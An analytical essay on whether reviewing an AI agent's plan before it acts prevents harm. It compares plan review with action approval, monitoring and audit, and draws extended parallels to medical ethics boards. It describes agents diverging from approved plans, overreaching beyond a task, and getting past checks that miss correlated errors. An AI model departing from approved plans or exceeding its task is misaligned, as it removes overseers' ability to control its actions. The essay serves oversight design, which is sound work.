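# Does reviewing an AI agent's plan before it acts prevent harm?

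## Checking work before, during and after it is done

Plan review is a safety check on AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, sending messages or editing files. The agent first writes a plan of the steps it intends to take, and a person or another model approves, changes or rejects the plan before the agent carries out any of it. Medical research has used a similar check for decades, in which a committee must approve a study on people before it begins. In both settings, other checks follow during and after the work, so the value of the advance check depends partly on what the later checks would have caught without it.

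Take a company that asks an agent to tidy its shared drive. The agent looks through the folders, presents this plan and waits for approval:

1. List every file with its size, owner and date of last change.
2. Create a folder for each department and move the files into it.
3. Rename files to a common pattern.
4. Delete duplicates and any file that nobody has changed in three years.
5. Post a summary of the changes to the staff channel.

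Step 4 of the plan destroys files, although the company only asked for tidying. A reviewer can remove that step or have the agent move old files to an archive instead. Step 2 moves every file, which may break links and scripts that rely on the old locations. Both are visible risks, meaning that a careful reviewer could recognise them from the plan alone.

Other dangers are not visible to the reviewer. A payroll program might read a particular spreadsheet every month without anyone present knowing it. The agent may treat two files as duplicates because they share a name, without comparing their contents. The reviewer also can't tell whether the agent, if it lacks permission to open a folder, will skip it, ask, or look for a password.

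Software developers meet the same gap in ordinary work. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten practitioners about the plans that coding agents write for them. One described a plan that depended on a connection between two systems that a network rule blocked; the rule was buried in another team's wiki. Another said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head". A sample of ten people from the researchers' own professional networks cannot show how often this happens, but the examples show that a polished plan can rest on a false premise without any sign of it in the text.

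### How an agent works, and what plan mode adds

An agent consists of a language model and the software around it, which engineers call a harness. The model cannot open or change a file by itself. It writes out an action, such as a command that lists the contents of a folder. The harness runs the command and adds the result to the text that the model reads next, and the model chooses another action based on it. This repeats until the model treats the task as finished or someone stops it. Tidying a large drive may take hundreds of rounds. The agent has seen few of the results when it writes its plan, so it must predict most of what it will do, and the plan condenses that prediction heavily.

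Several coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, have a plan mode that pauses for the user's approval. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code first reads files and runs commands to explore, while the software blocks edits. It then writes a plan, which the user can approve, edit directly or send back for more planning. The agent starts editing only after approval. The data company Snowflake has a similar plan mode for its own coding agent. In that mode, the agent can read, search and ask clarifying questions but cannot modify files, according to Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode*.

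The software does not enforce the block on edits in Claude Code terminal sessions where the user has made available a setting that skips permission checks. In those sessions, the only safeguard against edits is the instruction to plan.

Approving a plan in Claude Code ends plan mode and moves the session into another permission mode, a setting that fixes which actions the agent may take without asking. The user picks this mode in the same click as the approval, and the choice can determine whether step 4 of the tidying plan leads to a prompt, a refusal or a deletion without a prompt. If the user chooses to approve edits manually, the software asks before most commands that could change anything, including deletions. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in the user's place, and its default rules block the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. Where auto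 mode is unavailable, the menu instead offers to accept edits automatically. If the user chooses that option, ordinary deletion commands inside the agent's working folder run without a prompt.

None of these modes, as Anthropic describes them, checks the agent's actions against the plan itself. The reviewing model in auto mode looks for actions that go beyond the user's request, among other things. With a binding approval, the software would block any departure from the plan or send it back for a new decision. Users can set up part of this themselves. A deny rule blocks a named kind of command in every permission mode. The reviewing model also takes into account a boundary that the user only types into the conversation ("don't delete anything"), but that boundary can be lost when the software condenses a long session to save space.

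Where approval does not bind, the agent may depart from the approved plan (plan–execution divergence) or go beyond the task (overreach). The two often occur together, as when the agent finishes the shared drive and moves on to an employee's private folders. But an agent that forgets the summary in step 5 has diverged without overreaching, and step 4 is arguably overreach written into the plan. Reviewers can object only to overreach that appears in the plan. Divergence is common enough to matter. When Felder and colleagues had Claude Code and Codex carry out plans from their own plan modes, the agents kept 11 of the 18 commitments that reviewers had added.

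### Four moments for a check

Plan review differs from action approval, in which a person or model allows or denies a single action just before the agent takes it. Claude Code's permission prompts are an example. Someone answering a prompt sees the exact command, which the plan did not contain, but may have lost track of what the whole sequence of actions will do. Monitoring means checking work while it is under way, with the power to stop it. Audit means checking the record after the work is finished.

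| Check | When | What the reviewer has to go on | What the reviewer can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan review | Before any step of the plan | The agent's stated intentions | Any harm that the plan would cause |
| Action approval | Just before one action | The exact action | That action |
| Monitoring | During the work | Actions and results so far | The rest of the work |
| Audit | After the work | The full record | A repeat, and any damage that someone can still reverse |

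Reviewers who check the work later, in the lower rows of the table, know more about what the agent did but can do less about it. For example, an auditor who finds that the agent deleted the payroll spreadsheet knows far more than the person who approved the plan, but can restore the file only if the company has a backup.

One product can combine several of these checks. When an agent in Claude Code's auto mode hands part of its job to a second agent, the reviewing model checks the subtask description before the second agent starts, the actions that need its review during the work, and the finished work and final report at the end. If the last check finds a problem, the first agent still receives the report, with a security warning at the top.

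All four checks can decay into rubber-stamping, which is approval without the scrutiny it implies. An approval record looks the same whether or not anyone read the plan.

### How an ethics board reviews a study

An ethics board is a committee that must approve research on people before it starts. It is called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States and usually a research ethics committee elsewhere. The US requirement dates from the National Research Act of 1974, which followed the Tuskegee syphilis study. Penicillin was the standard treatment for syphilis by 1943, but the Public Health Service did not offer it to participants with the disease until a 1972 press article described their mistreatment, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

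The main document the board reviews is the protocol, the written plan of the study. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the European text of an international standard for drug trials, lists what a protocol should generally contain, including the trial's aims and design, the criteria for admitting and excluding participants, each treatment with its dose and schedule, the methods for recording harmful effects, and the rules for stopping one person's treatment or the whole trial. Boards also read the consent forms, the recruitment advertisements, a summary of existing knowledge about the drug, and evidence of the investigator's qualifications. The tidying plan has no comparable stopping rules to specify when the agent should give up and ask.

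For research that US federal agencies conduct or support, the board must apply the criteria in the Common Rule, a regulation published in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. The study must minimise risks to participants through sound design and, where appropriate, by using procedures they are already undergoing for their own care. The remaining risks must be reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge. The selection of participants must be equitable, and investigators must obtain and document informed consent unless the rules allow a waiver. Where appropriate, the protocol must also provide for monitoring the data for safety and for protecting privacy. Under the regulation, boards should not weigh the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge, such as effects on public policy. A board should therefore be judged as a check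 on harm to participants, not on wider effects.

A board has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflict of interest may not take part in the review. The board can approve a study, require changes or reject it. A single experienced member may review certain studies with no more than minimal risk. That member can approve a study or ask for changes, but only the full board can reject one.

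Approval here is binding in the sense defined above. Under the European Medicines Agency's text, investigators may not change or depart from the protocol until the board has approved an amendment, except to remove an immediate hazard to participants or, where regulations permit, to make purely logistical or administrative changes. American boards also review riskier ongoing studies at least once a year. They may send an observer, and they can suspend or end their approval if investigators ignore their requirements or if participants suffer unexpected serious harm. These controls are legal and administrative, so they don't physically prevent a doctor from giving the wrong dose, and the board relies heavily on investigators to report their own departures from the protocol.

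Once the study is running, other people do most of the checking. Monitors act for the sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial, and must not help run it at the site they check. They confirm that participants were eligible and gave consent, compare the reported data with the original records and follow up deviations from the protocol. A data monitoring committee reviews the accumulating results at intervals and recommends that the sponsor continue, modify or stop the trial. Many trials have no such committee, and the US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) advises sponsors on when one would be useful. The sponsor also appoints auditors from outside the trial to examine whether its procedures are adequate to ensure compliance. Inspectors from the regulator examine documents, facilities and records.

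Monitors and data monitoring committees do monitoring as defined here, although the sponsor they report to usually decides whether to stop the trial. Auditors and inspectors mostly do audit, though they sometimes arrive while a trial is still running. Action approval has no close counterpart in a trial, since no committee approves each injection, so a trial depends more on its protocol than an agent needs to depend on its plan.

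### What it means for review to prevent harm

How much harm does advance review prevent, compared with no review and with later checks? Harm here means damage to people or to things they value, such as an injured participant, a leaked record or a lost file. Some notation keeps the comparisons apart. Let H(none) be the expected harm from a piece of work that nobody checks, H(plan) the harm with advance review alone, H(later) the harm with action approval, monitoring and audit but no advance review, and H(both) the harm with everything in place. Then:

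- H(none) − H(plan) is what advance review prevents on its own.
- H(later) − H(both) is what it adds for an organisation that already has the later checks.

Plan review can prevent much less harm when added to a later check than when used alone. In an invented example, one unchecked tidying job in ten destroys records that take 50 hours to rebuild, so the expected loss is 5 hours per job. Plan review that catches half of these cases saves 2.5 hours per job. Action approval that stops four in five leaves an expected loss of 1 hour. If plan review catches only cases that action approval would also stop, adding it saves nothing. If the two catch cases independently, adding it saves half an hour. Someone with the staff for only one kind of check would want to compare the expected harm with plan review alone, H(plan), to the expected harm with action approval alone, H(later).

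Few studies measure any of these quantities. Counting the plans reviewers changed or the problems they pointed out is much easier, but these counts are evidence about harm only if the danger was visible, the reviewer acted on it and the agent kept to the revised plan. Medicine has not settled whether prior review prevents harm either. GAO found in 2023 that the two US agencies overseeing ethics boards had not assessed how effectively board review protects participants.

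Research on plans often concerns whether planning makes an agent better at its task, which is a separate question from whether reviewing the plan prevents harm. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis by Liu and colleagues of 16,991 runs by programming agents, in which agents resolved more software issues with a suitable plan but did worse with a poor plan than with none. A plan can have these effects without anyone reviewing it. Review could also prevent a disaster without raising the success rate. In the *WAYPOINT* experiment, agents carried out 32 plans that people had reviewed and did 16 further runs with no plan. All 48 runs passed every test of the required behaviour. Those tests checked whether the requested feature worked, so they would not have detected a deletion or a leak that left the feature intact.

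## What must hold for plan review to prevent harm

Since few studies measure harm directly, anyone who wants to know how much of it plan review prevents has to piece the answer together from smaller measurements. Review prevents a harm only if the danger is visible in the plan, the reviewer notices it and objects, and the objection binds what the agent then does. If any link in this chain fails, the harm happens anyway. The share of harm prevented is therefore a product:

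share prevented = v × d × b

- v (visibility) is the share of harmful plans whose danger a careful reader could recognise from the plan.
- d (detection) is the share of those visible dangers to which the reviewer objects.
- b (binding) is the share of those objections that hold, meaning that the agent does not do the harmful thing anyway.

Each rate applies only to the cases that got through the previous step, so the rates need not be independent. But each rate must come from cases like those it is applied to. A detection rate from an experiment with obvious dangers would be too high for the subtler ones in everyday plans. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list for human oversight of AI in general: catching errors depends on whether they are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work.

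Reviewers cannot spot a harm if the plan leaves out the information that would reveal it, however carefully they read. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a coding agent to remove old build files and recompile. The agent proposes a standard command, which runs instructions stored in a project file. Those instructions delete only temporary files in one project, but in another they also delete the source code and its history. The command is identical in both, and a plan that said "clean and rebuild" would give reviewers even less information.

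An objection can also come too late to have any effect. Zhu and Cai (2026) warn in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that an approval prompt may appear after the meaningful decision has been made. For instance, an agent planning a purchase might email suppliers for quotes and disclose the budget before anyone sees the plan.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Of 1,000 plans, 10 would lead to harm, and the danger is visible in 6 of those 10 plans. The reviewer objects to 60% of the 6, or 3.6 on average, and 80% of those objections prevent the harm. Review therefore prevents about 2.9 of the 10 harms (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.288). Of the 7.1 that remain, 4 were not visible in the plan, 2.4 were visible but missed by the reviewer, and 0.7 happened despite an objection.

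The reviewer also objects to 99 of the 990 harmless plans (10%). Fewer than one objection in 28 concerns a harmful plan, so a reviewer who learns this from experience may well object less often.

Changing one rate at a time shows which of them limits the result:

| Change | v | d | b | Harms prevented, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.9 |
| Every danger is visible | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
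| The reviewer objects to every visible danger | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Every objection holds | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 3.6 |
| The reviewer skims | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Objections hold in 11 cases of 18 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.61 | 2.2 |

The last row uses the rate at which agents kept commitments that reviewers added in the experiment by Felder and colleagues, although most of those commitments weren't about preventing harm.

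No single improvement in the table prevents even half of the harms. The lowest rate has the most room for improvement, and it limits how much raising the other rates helps. If the reviewer skims, perfect enforcement raises the result only from 1.0 to 1.2, so an organisation in that position should first get its reviewer to read the plans carefully.

A stricter reviewer prevents more harm but objects to more harmless plans. If the reviewer objected to 90% of the visible dangers and 30% of the harmless plans, review would prevent 4.3 harms and raise 297 needless objections. Better information can reduce both harm and needless objections. Wu and colleagues tested an AI approver on pairs of commands that looked the same, only one of which did damage. The approver blocked 61.8% of the harmless commands when it had only the conversation to go on. With a report of what each command did in a sandbox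 (an isolated copy of the workspace), it blocked 1.0% of them, and fewer of the harmful tasks ended in damage.

Preventing 2.9 harms is worth the effort only if the harms are large enough. At five minutes a plan, reading 1,000 plans takes 83 hours, and sorting out 99 needless objections at ten minutes each takes another 17. If each harm takes 50 hours to repair, those 100 hours of review save 144 hours of repairs. At ten minutes a plan, review takes more time than it saves. This calculation also assumes that all harms are equally bad. If the 4 invisible harms were each ten times as bad as the 6 visible ones, review would prevent only 6% of the damage.

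### Harm that someone can stop or undo

For monitoring to prevent harm, the harm must unfold slowly enough to stop, and the monitor must see signs of it and act before the damage is complete. A monitor may have time to stop an agent that copies private files one at a time for an hour, but not one that deletes a folder with a single command. Similarly, a drug trial committee that finds liver damage in the first 50 participants can protect people who would have joined later, but it cannot prevent the injuries it found.

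An audit helps only if the harm appears in the record, the auditor finds it, and someone can then undo it or use the lesson in the next run. Repair is often partial. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares how well agents clean up after a harmful action. One rater preferred an agent that had promptly deleted a false tweet and posted a correction, but anyone who had already read the tweet may still have believed it.

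The case for checking in advance is stronger when more of the harm is irreversible. In the invented example, suppose an auditor later finds 90% of the harms and fully repairs the reversible ones among them. If 5 of the 10 harms are reversible, the audit undoes 4.5, more than the 2.9 that plan review prevents. If all 10 are leaked passwords that thieves use immediately, the audit undoes none, while plan review still prevents 2.9.

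Wu and colleagues' results fit this reasoning. One system they tested, YoloFS, lets each command run and then shows the agent a summary of the changed files so that it can undo the changes. In 102 tasks where a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file, 35.3% of runs with YoloFS ended in harm, compared with 71.6% of runs without approval. In 682 other tasks, whose harms included leaked credentials, the figures were 21.2% with YoloFS and 19.7% without approval. Wu and colleagues explain that nobody can take back a credential once the agent has sent it. The 1.5-point gap is about ten tasks, each run once, and YoloFS ran inside different agent software from the runs without approval, so the second comparison is better evidence that undoing changes didn't help than that it increased harm.

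Action approval also comes before the harm, so irreversibility alone is not a reason to prefer plan review. Plan review has the advantage when the danger lies in a combination of steps. Copying a customer list into a shared folder may be fine, and so may making the folder public, but a plan that does both would leak the list. An organisation that reviews plans can then reserve action approval for irreversible steps. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent system in which a model decides which actions need a person's approval. The model's instructions single out irreversible or potentially harmful actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase, and direct it to ask when unsure.

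### Checks that miss the same things

Safety engineers call the use of several protections defence in depth. They often picture the protections as slices of Swiss cheese, where a hazard gets through only if the holes in all the slices line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that AI safety needs this approach because no single technique is reliable enough.

If checks fail independently, their miss rates multiply. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives the example of an inspector who finds 70% of faults. A second, independent inspector of equal skill would raise the share found to 91% (1 − 0.3²), and a third to 97.3%.

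Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested whether automated checks on agents' actions make independent errors, using 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. Both missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. Fixed rules that match patterns in the text missed 13.4% alone, but the rules and one of the judges together missed only 1.3%, about what independence predicts.

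Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. For the two judges, n = ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105 ≈ 1.3, so the second judge added about a third of a layer. For the rules and the judge, n was about 2. Yang could not determine how much of the judges' overlap came from cases that are hard for any checker and how much came from tendencies the models share. The test also did not include an attacker who adapted to the checks. Using a second judge from another company may not remove the overlap, since *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers make correlated errors.

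Improving one check does not necessarily improve the whole set. When Yang added rules for cloud services to the rule layer, the layer's miss rate fell by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that groups of three judges had missed.

A second reader of the same plan can't see what it leaves out either. If the plan for tidying the shared drive doesn't mention the payroll program, five readers may all miss it. Zhu and Cai make the same point about an AI critic that works from the same misleading context as the agent. Someone who sees the actual commands, or who knows the payroll system, has different information. Plan review and action approval should therefore overlap less in what they miss than two reviews of one plan, though this is inferred from what each reviewer sees and has not been measured.

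### How a check changes the work around it

The chain covers only harms that a reviewer stops by objecting. Review may also prevent harm earlier, because people who expect a review may propose something different. In *How ethics committees and requirements are structuring health research in the Philippines*, a social scientist described abandoning planned experiments "over the mere thought that I wouldn't get approved". No record of board decisions would include those experiments, and nobody can tell whether abandoning them protected participants from harm or deprived them of useful research.

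Health insurance offers a larger example. *Evaluation of Prior Authorization in Medicare Nonemergent Ambulance Transport* examined a rule that required advance approval for certain routine ambulance trips under Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. Use of the service fell sharply, with no evidence of a rise in emergency visits or unplanned hospital admissions. The drop may be due partly to refusals and partly to people not making requests. The rule began in the states with the heaviest use, so it would probably have a smaller effect elsewhere.

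An agent might write a safer plan if its instructions mention a reviewer, or it might only make the plan read better. If only the wording improves, the plan is just as dangerous and the danger is harder for the reviewer to see.

Approving a plan may also make later checkers less careful. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects in images of circuit boards. Some worked alone, while others received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected first. The robot's marks were correct for three rounds, and then it missed 5 defects. Students working with the robot found 3.3 of those 5 on average, while students working alone found 4.2. Both groups looked at almost the whole surface of each board, so the students working with the robot seem to have looked less attentively.

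In Cymek's later study, people inspected images in a task modelled on breast cancer screening. Second inspectors who could see the first inspector's marks spent less time searching, while those who could not showed no sign of reduced effort. Pairs found more targets than lone inspectors whether or not the marks were visible. An organisation could apply this by giving monitors the agent's plan without telling them that someone has approved it.

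In the invented example, plan review could lose most of its benefit if later checkers relax. Suppose later checks alone stop 6 of the 10 harms and let 4 through. If plan review first prevents 2.9 and the later checks still stop 60% of the rest, 2.8 harms get through. If the later checkers instead become about a fifth less effective, as the robot's partners did, they stop 47% of the rest and 3.8 harms get through. Plan review then reduces the total by 0.2 harms instead of 1.2. If the later checkers stopped less than 44% of the rest, adding plan review would increase the total harm.

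Some software developers show signs of this habit. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. People can also be less careful when reviewing the plan itself. Half of the ten practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they expected to inspect the result or could reverse it.

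### How far the comparison with ethics boards goes

Research protocols and agent plans are both limited because they describe work that has not happened yet. According to *Reconsidering 'ethics' and 'quality' in healthcare research*, conventional ethics review judges how well researchers have foreseen ethical problems and designed the protocol around them. *Rethinking ethical reflexivity and oversight in health research through an ecosystem approach*, a workshop report, argues that some matters can only be addressed meaningfully outside ethics review, including how researchers respond to unforeseeable difficulties while collecting data. Similarly, reviewing an agent's plan can't meaningfully address how the agent will respond if it unexpectedly lacks permission to open a folder.

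A board can bring in outside specialists, who may not vote, and a member with a conflict of interest may only provide information. But the person reviewing an agent's plan is often the one who wants the task done. Mitchell and colleagues describe this double role of user and overseer as a weakness of current systems. Under the boards' rules, that person could answer questions about the plan but not approve it.

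Research ethics boards also take longer than people reviewing an agent's plan. *Awareness of Medical Professionals Regarding Research Ethics in a Tertiary Care Hospital* cites a survey by Rajab and colleagues in which full committee review took 20.5 days on average and meetings lasted 45 to 120 minutes. Most of those days were presumably spent waiting, so the total is weak evidence of how closely anyone read the protocol. In interviews by Felder and colleagues, one person spent less than five minutes on a plan, and another would read at most one page before accepting it.

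Slow review is easier to justify for a trial because one approval covers many people. If a board spent a two-hour meeting on a trial with 300 participants, that would be 24 seconds per participant. Approval of an agent's plan usually covers one run, although that run may affect everyone on the payroll. Slow review becomes easier to justify when an organisation reviews one plan for a job that agents will repeat every night, because the approval then covers many runs.

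The legal difference is even larger. Under the US drug regulator's rules in the eCFR, an institution's officials may block a study that its board approved, but they may not approve one that the board refused. The board must also decide which projects need someone other than the investigator to confirm that nothing important has changed since the last review. An agent's plan has no such legal standing by default, and the user can overrule any objection to it. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, as Gaube and colleagues note, but this requirement does not create a general duty to keep an agent to an approved plan.

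A team can run an agent's plan on a copy of the shared drive and see what breaks. Researchers planning a drug trial have no equivalent test, because they can't copy the participants.

Evidence from ethics boards is most useful for estimating visibility, meaning how much of the eventual harm a careful reader could have foreseen from a written plan. It is weaker evidence about detection, because a committee may have weeks to decide and a user only five minutes. It is weakest on binding, which depends on law and professional duty in medicine but on software settings for agents.

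## What studies of ethics boards show about catching risks in advance

Ethics boards have reviewed research on people for about half a century, but no study gives a usable estimate of how much harm they prevent. Researchers have instead measured things that are easy to count, such as how many members a board has, how long its reviews take and how often two boards disagree. Some of this work is relevant to detection, the share of visible dangers that a reviewer objects to, but very little of it helps show what would have happened to participants without a board.

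### What researchers have measured

Two reviews cover most of the older literature. *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) collected 43 studies of American boards. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) searched more widely, screening 4,234 titles and keeping 198 articles published between 1979 and 2014, about half of them from North America. Some articles measured several things, so the counts below overlap.

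| What the article measured | Articles, of 198 |
|---|---|
| The board's structures and procedures | 104 |
| How the board makes decisions | 71 |
| Board members' views | 65 |
| Variation between boards | 61 |
| Time taken for review | 54 |
| Costs | 24 |
| Researchers' views | 23 |
| Checks after approval | 23 |
| Research participants' views | 4 |

Nicholls and colleagues sorted the outcomes measured in studies of ethics boards into 19 themes, none of which was injury to participants. One study counted the sheets of A4 paper that committee members received. Of the 92 articles that used surveys, 63 covered board members and 4 covered participants. Researchers who studied participants mostly asked them whether they had understood the study they were in, or what they thought ethics committees were for.

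Sixteen articles discussed the quality or effectiveness of boards' decisions, but none defined either term in a measurable way. Only two followed a board's work over time. One traced the projects that a British committee approved between 1970 and 1978 and found that researchers had completed 43% and abandoned 20%. These figures don't show what happened to the participants.

The search covered only English-language articles, mainly from medical databases, and ended in March 2014, but later work describes the same gap. *Some reflections on evaluating institutional review board effectiveness* (2015) argues that more studies of staffing, review times and consistency will not show whether boards work unless researchers also collect data on participants' welfare and rights. Penn LDI's *Evaluating the Quality of Research Ethics Review and Oversight* describes a later analysis of ten instruments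 for rating boards. GAO cites that analysis and both reviews as evidence that nobody has a validated measure of how well boards protect people.

### Official attempts to measure protection

In 1998, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services recommended that agencies work out how to evaluate ethics boards' performance, and a presidential commission made a similar recommendation in 2011. According to GAO, the agencies never settled on a method. While revising the Common Rule, they considered a central database of adverse events, which they hoped to use to compare boards. An adverse event is any unfavourable medical occurrence in a participant, whether or not the study caused it. The agencies dropped the idea after many commenters objected that reports from such varied studies would not support general conclusions.

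GAO gives several reasons why a board's effect is hard to measure. A board is one of several protections, so its contribution is hard to separate from those of the sponsor, the investigator and the research staff. Nobody has clearly explained how a board's review is supposed to protect participants. Little money is available for research on the question.

Experts have suggested substitute measures, including audits of board meetings by outside peers, surveys of participants, and mock protocols that contain known ethical problems. Mock protocols come closest to measuring how well a board detects problems, because the testers know what it should find. But they would cover only the kinds of flaw that testers think to plant, and catching those flaws would not show that the board's reviews protect people in real studies.

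HHS asked its advisory committee on research protections (SACHRP) how to measure whether ethics boards are effective. SACHRP (2023) recommended relying for now on inspections, accreditation and training, and funding research into better measures. The committee acknowledged that the existing measures are proxies, since a board with well-trained members may still be overworked, for example. It also worried that boards would work to whatever standard the government chose, as schools do when officials judge them by test scores.

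Inspection results illustrate how indirectly such proxies measure harm. According to GAO, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) completed 1,599 inspections of boards between 2010 and 2021 and found serious noncompliance in 4%. HHS's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) completed 88, and 42% ended in a finding against the board's conduct. OHRP officials describe their inspections as more thorough, which may explain part of the gap. The most common problems in the FDA's letters were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. A few of OHRP's findings concerned danger more directly, such as boards that had approved studies without enough information about the risk to participants. But SACHRP noted that FDA inspectors are unlikely to cite a board for accepting an unreasonable balance of risk and benefit, which is the judgement that matters most for harm.

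The agencies formed a working group in October 2023 and held a public webinar a year later. *OHRP and FDA Webinar Summary and Resources* (Salim, 2025) lists the four approaches the speakers discussed: checking compliance after approval, accreditation and peer review, participants' experiences, and the quality of boards' deliberations. One speaker, who chairs boards at a commercial review company, cautioned that participants' experiences may be an unreliable guide, because staff may not run a study as approved and much of what upsets participants is outside a board's control. The speakers also said the field still needed to agree on what "effectiveness" means.

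GAO lists its recommendation on measuring effectiveness as partially addressed, as of its latest entry in June 2024. The government's capacity to do this work has since shrunk. HHS terminated the advisory committee effective 31 March 2025, according to HHS's *SACHRP Committee* page. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, estimates that the Office for Human Research Protections had about 10 staff after cuts that spring, compared with about 40 at full strength. HHS is also considering changes to the Common Rule that would reduce burdens on researchers and boards and expand exemptions. If it makes these changes without first measuring what harm review prevents, it will have no baseline for judging whether participants became less safe.

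### Boards that judged the same study

Without data on harm, researchers can still study whether different boards see the same problems in the same document. In *Consistency in decision making by research ethics committees* (2006), Angell, Sutton and colleagues compared decisions on 18 applications, each reviewed independently by three British committees. The committees reached consistent decisions on 11 applications and differed on the other 7.

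Some of that agreement would arise by chance, since most committees make similar decisions most of the time. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Angell and colleagues calculated a kappa of about 0.29, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The margin of error includes zero, and 18 applications are too few to give a more precise estimate.

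For *Reliability of Protocol Reviews for Animal Research* (2001), Plous and Herzog recruited 50 randomly selected committees that review animal research at American universities and colleges. Each committee supplied three protocols it had recently reviewed, and a second committee reviewed them without knowing who had written them. The two committees agreed no more often than chance would predict, even on protocols with painful procedures. These committees apply different rules from boards for research on people, and animals cannot consent, so for other kinds of review the result is only a warning that committees may be unreliable when they judge a written plan.

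Shah, Whittle and colleagues (2004) asked 188 chairs of American ethics boards to classify the risk of procedures in research on children, and the chairs disagreed. For allergy skin testing, 23% chose minimal risk, 43% a minor increase over minimal risk, and 27% more than a minor increase. The category matters because US rules set stricter conditions for riskier research on children. Some chairs may have agreed about the danger but differed over where the legal lines fall. Discussion among a whole board might also correct a chair whose view was unusual.

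Frequent disagreement between boards could mean that they miss a good share of visible dangers. If two boards each have an independent 60% chance of objecting to a protocol with a real and visible danger, exactly one will object in 48% of cases (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). But boards that notice everything and weigh it differently would also disagree often. SACHRP defends disagreement over weighing, on the grounds that the principles boards apply can conflict and two boards may justifiably give them different weight. Salim reports that the sociologist Laura Stark, who studied boards' meetings, observed that boards reach different decisions on the same protocol, but each often follows precedents from its own earlier cases.

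Researchers would have to record which dangers each board noticed, as well as how it voted, to tell these explanations apart. Even high agreement would not show that boards catch dangers, because two boards can agree when both have overlooked the same drug interaction.

### The fictitious device

In 2009 GAO directly tested whether ethics boards catch risks. Its undercover investigators invented a medical device, a gel that surgeons would pour into a patient's abdomen after an operation. They sent a protocol for testing it on people to three independent boards, which belong to no research institution and charge for their reviews. One board approved the study and the other two rejected it. After the test became public, the board that had approved the study agreed to take on no new studies under the drug regulator's rules and to let no new participants join ongoing ones. GAO reports that the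 board later closed.

Two boards recognised the problem from the documents they received, so the danger was visible in the sense used here, and the third board's approval was a failure of detection. With one failure in three attempts, the true rate of missing such a danger among similar boards could be almost anywhere between 1% and 91%. GAO chose independent boards because people had already questioned their diligence, and university boards might have done better or worse.

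The investigators also registered a fictitious board with the government, which accepted it. HHS officials said they did not check whether registrations were factual, lacked the staff to do so and did not think it worthwhile. A sponsor therefore could not rely on registration as evidence that anyone had vetted a board. The registry now carries a disclaimer that registration does not imply that a board is competent.

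### What boards ask researchers to change

When an ethics board requires changes, it has evidently read at least some of the proposal, but the changes may not reduce danger. Nicholls and colleagues cite research in which boards gave much more consideration to informed consent than to minimising risk or monitoring data for safety.

One reason may be that consent forms are easier to argue about. In *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working?*, Coleman and Bouësseau (2008) explain that weighing risks against benefits requires value judgements that usually have no clearly right answer, while the wording of a form seems possible to correct objectively. Some boards therefore spend most of their time on wording. Critics cited in the paper think this can backfire, because the rewritten forms may be longer and harder to understand.

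Burman, Breese and colleagues (2003) studied the changes local boards made to consent forms for two tuberculosis trials that a central board had already approved. The boards typically made more than 40 changes to a form, and about 85% of the changes affected the wording but not the meaning. Because this was a second review, the central board may already have dealt with the more serious problems. The study is therefore good evidence that repeating a review mostly adds edits, but weaker evidence about what a first review achieves.

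Changes to consent forms can still prevent harm if a clearer account of a drug's dangers leads someone at high risk to decline. Coleman and Bouësseau suggest testing whether review changes the number of people who refuse after going through the consent process. If the revised forms led nobody to refuse and left participants no better informed, the changes would have done very little to protect them.

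Changes to the study design are more promising evidence, but counting them would not measure prevention either. A board might lower a dose that was already safe, or require an extra blood test that adds discomfort and catches nothing. Long exchanges with a board are also hard to interpret. Nicholls and colleagues cite a study by de Jong and colleagues in which projects with more correspondence between researchers and the ethics committee were less likely to be published. The committee may have asked more questions about weak projects, or the delays may have damaged good ones.

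### Time and workload

There are few reliable figures for how long boards spend on each protocol. GAO reported in 1996 that some American boards had so many studies to review that they spent only one or two minutes on each. Members may have read the documents beforehand, so meeting time may understate the attention a protocol gets. Still, one or two minutes leaves little time for a member to raise a doubt and hear an answer.

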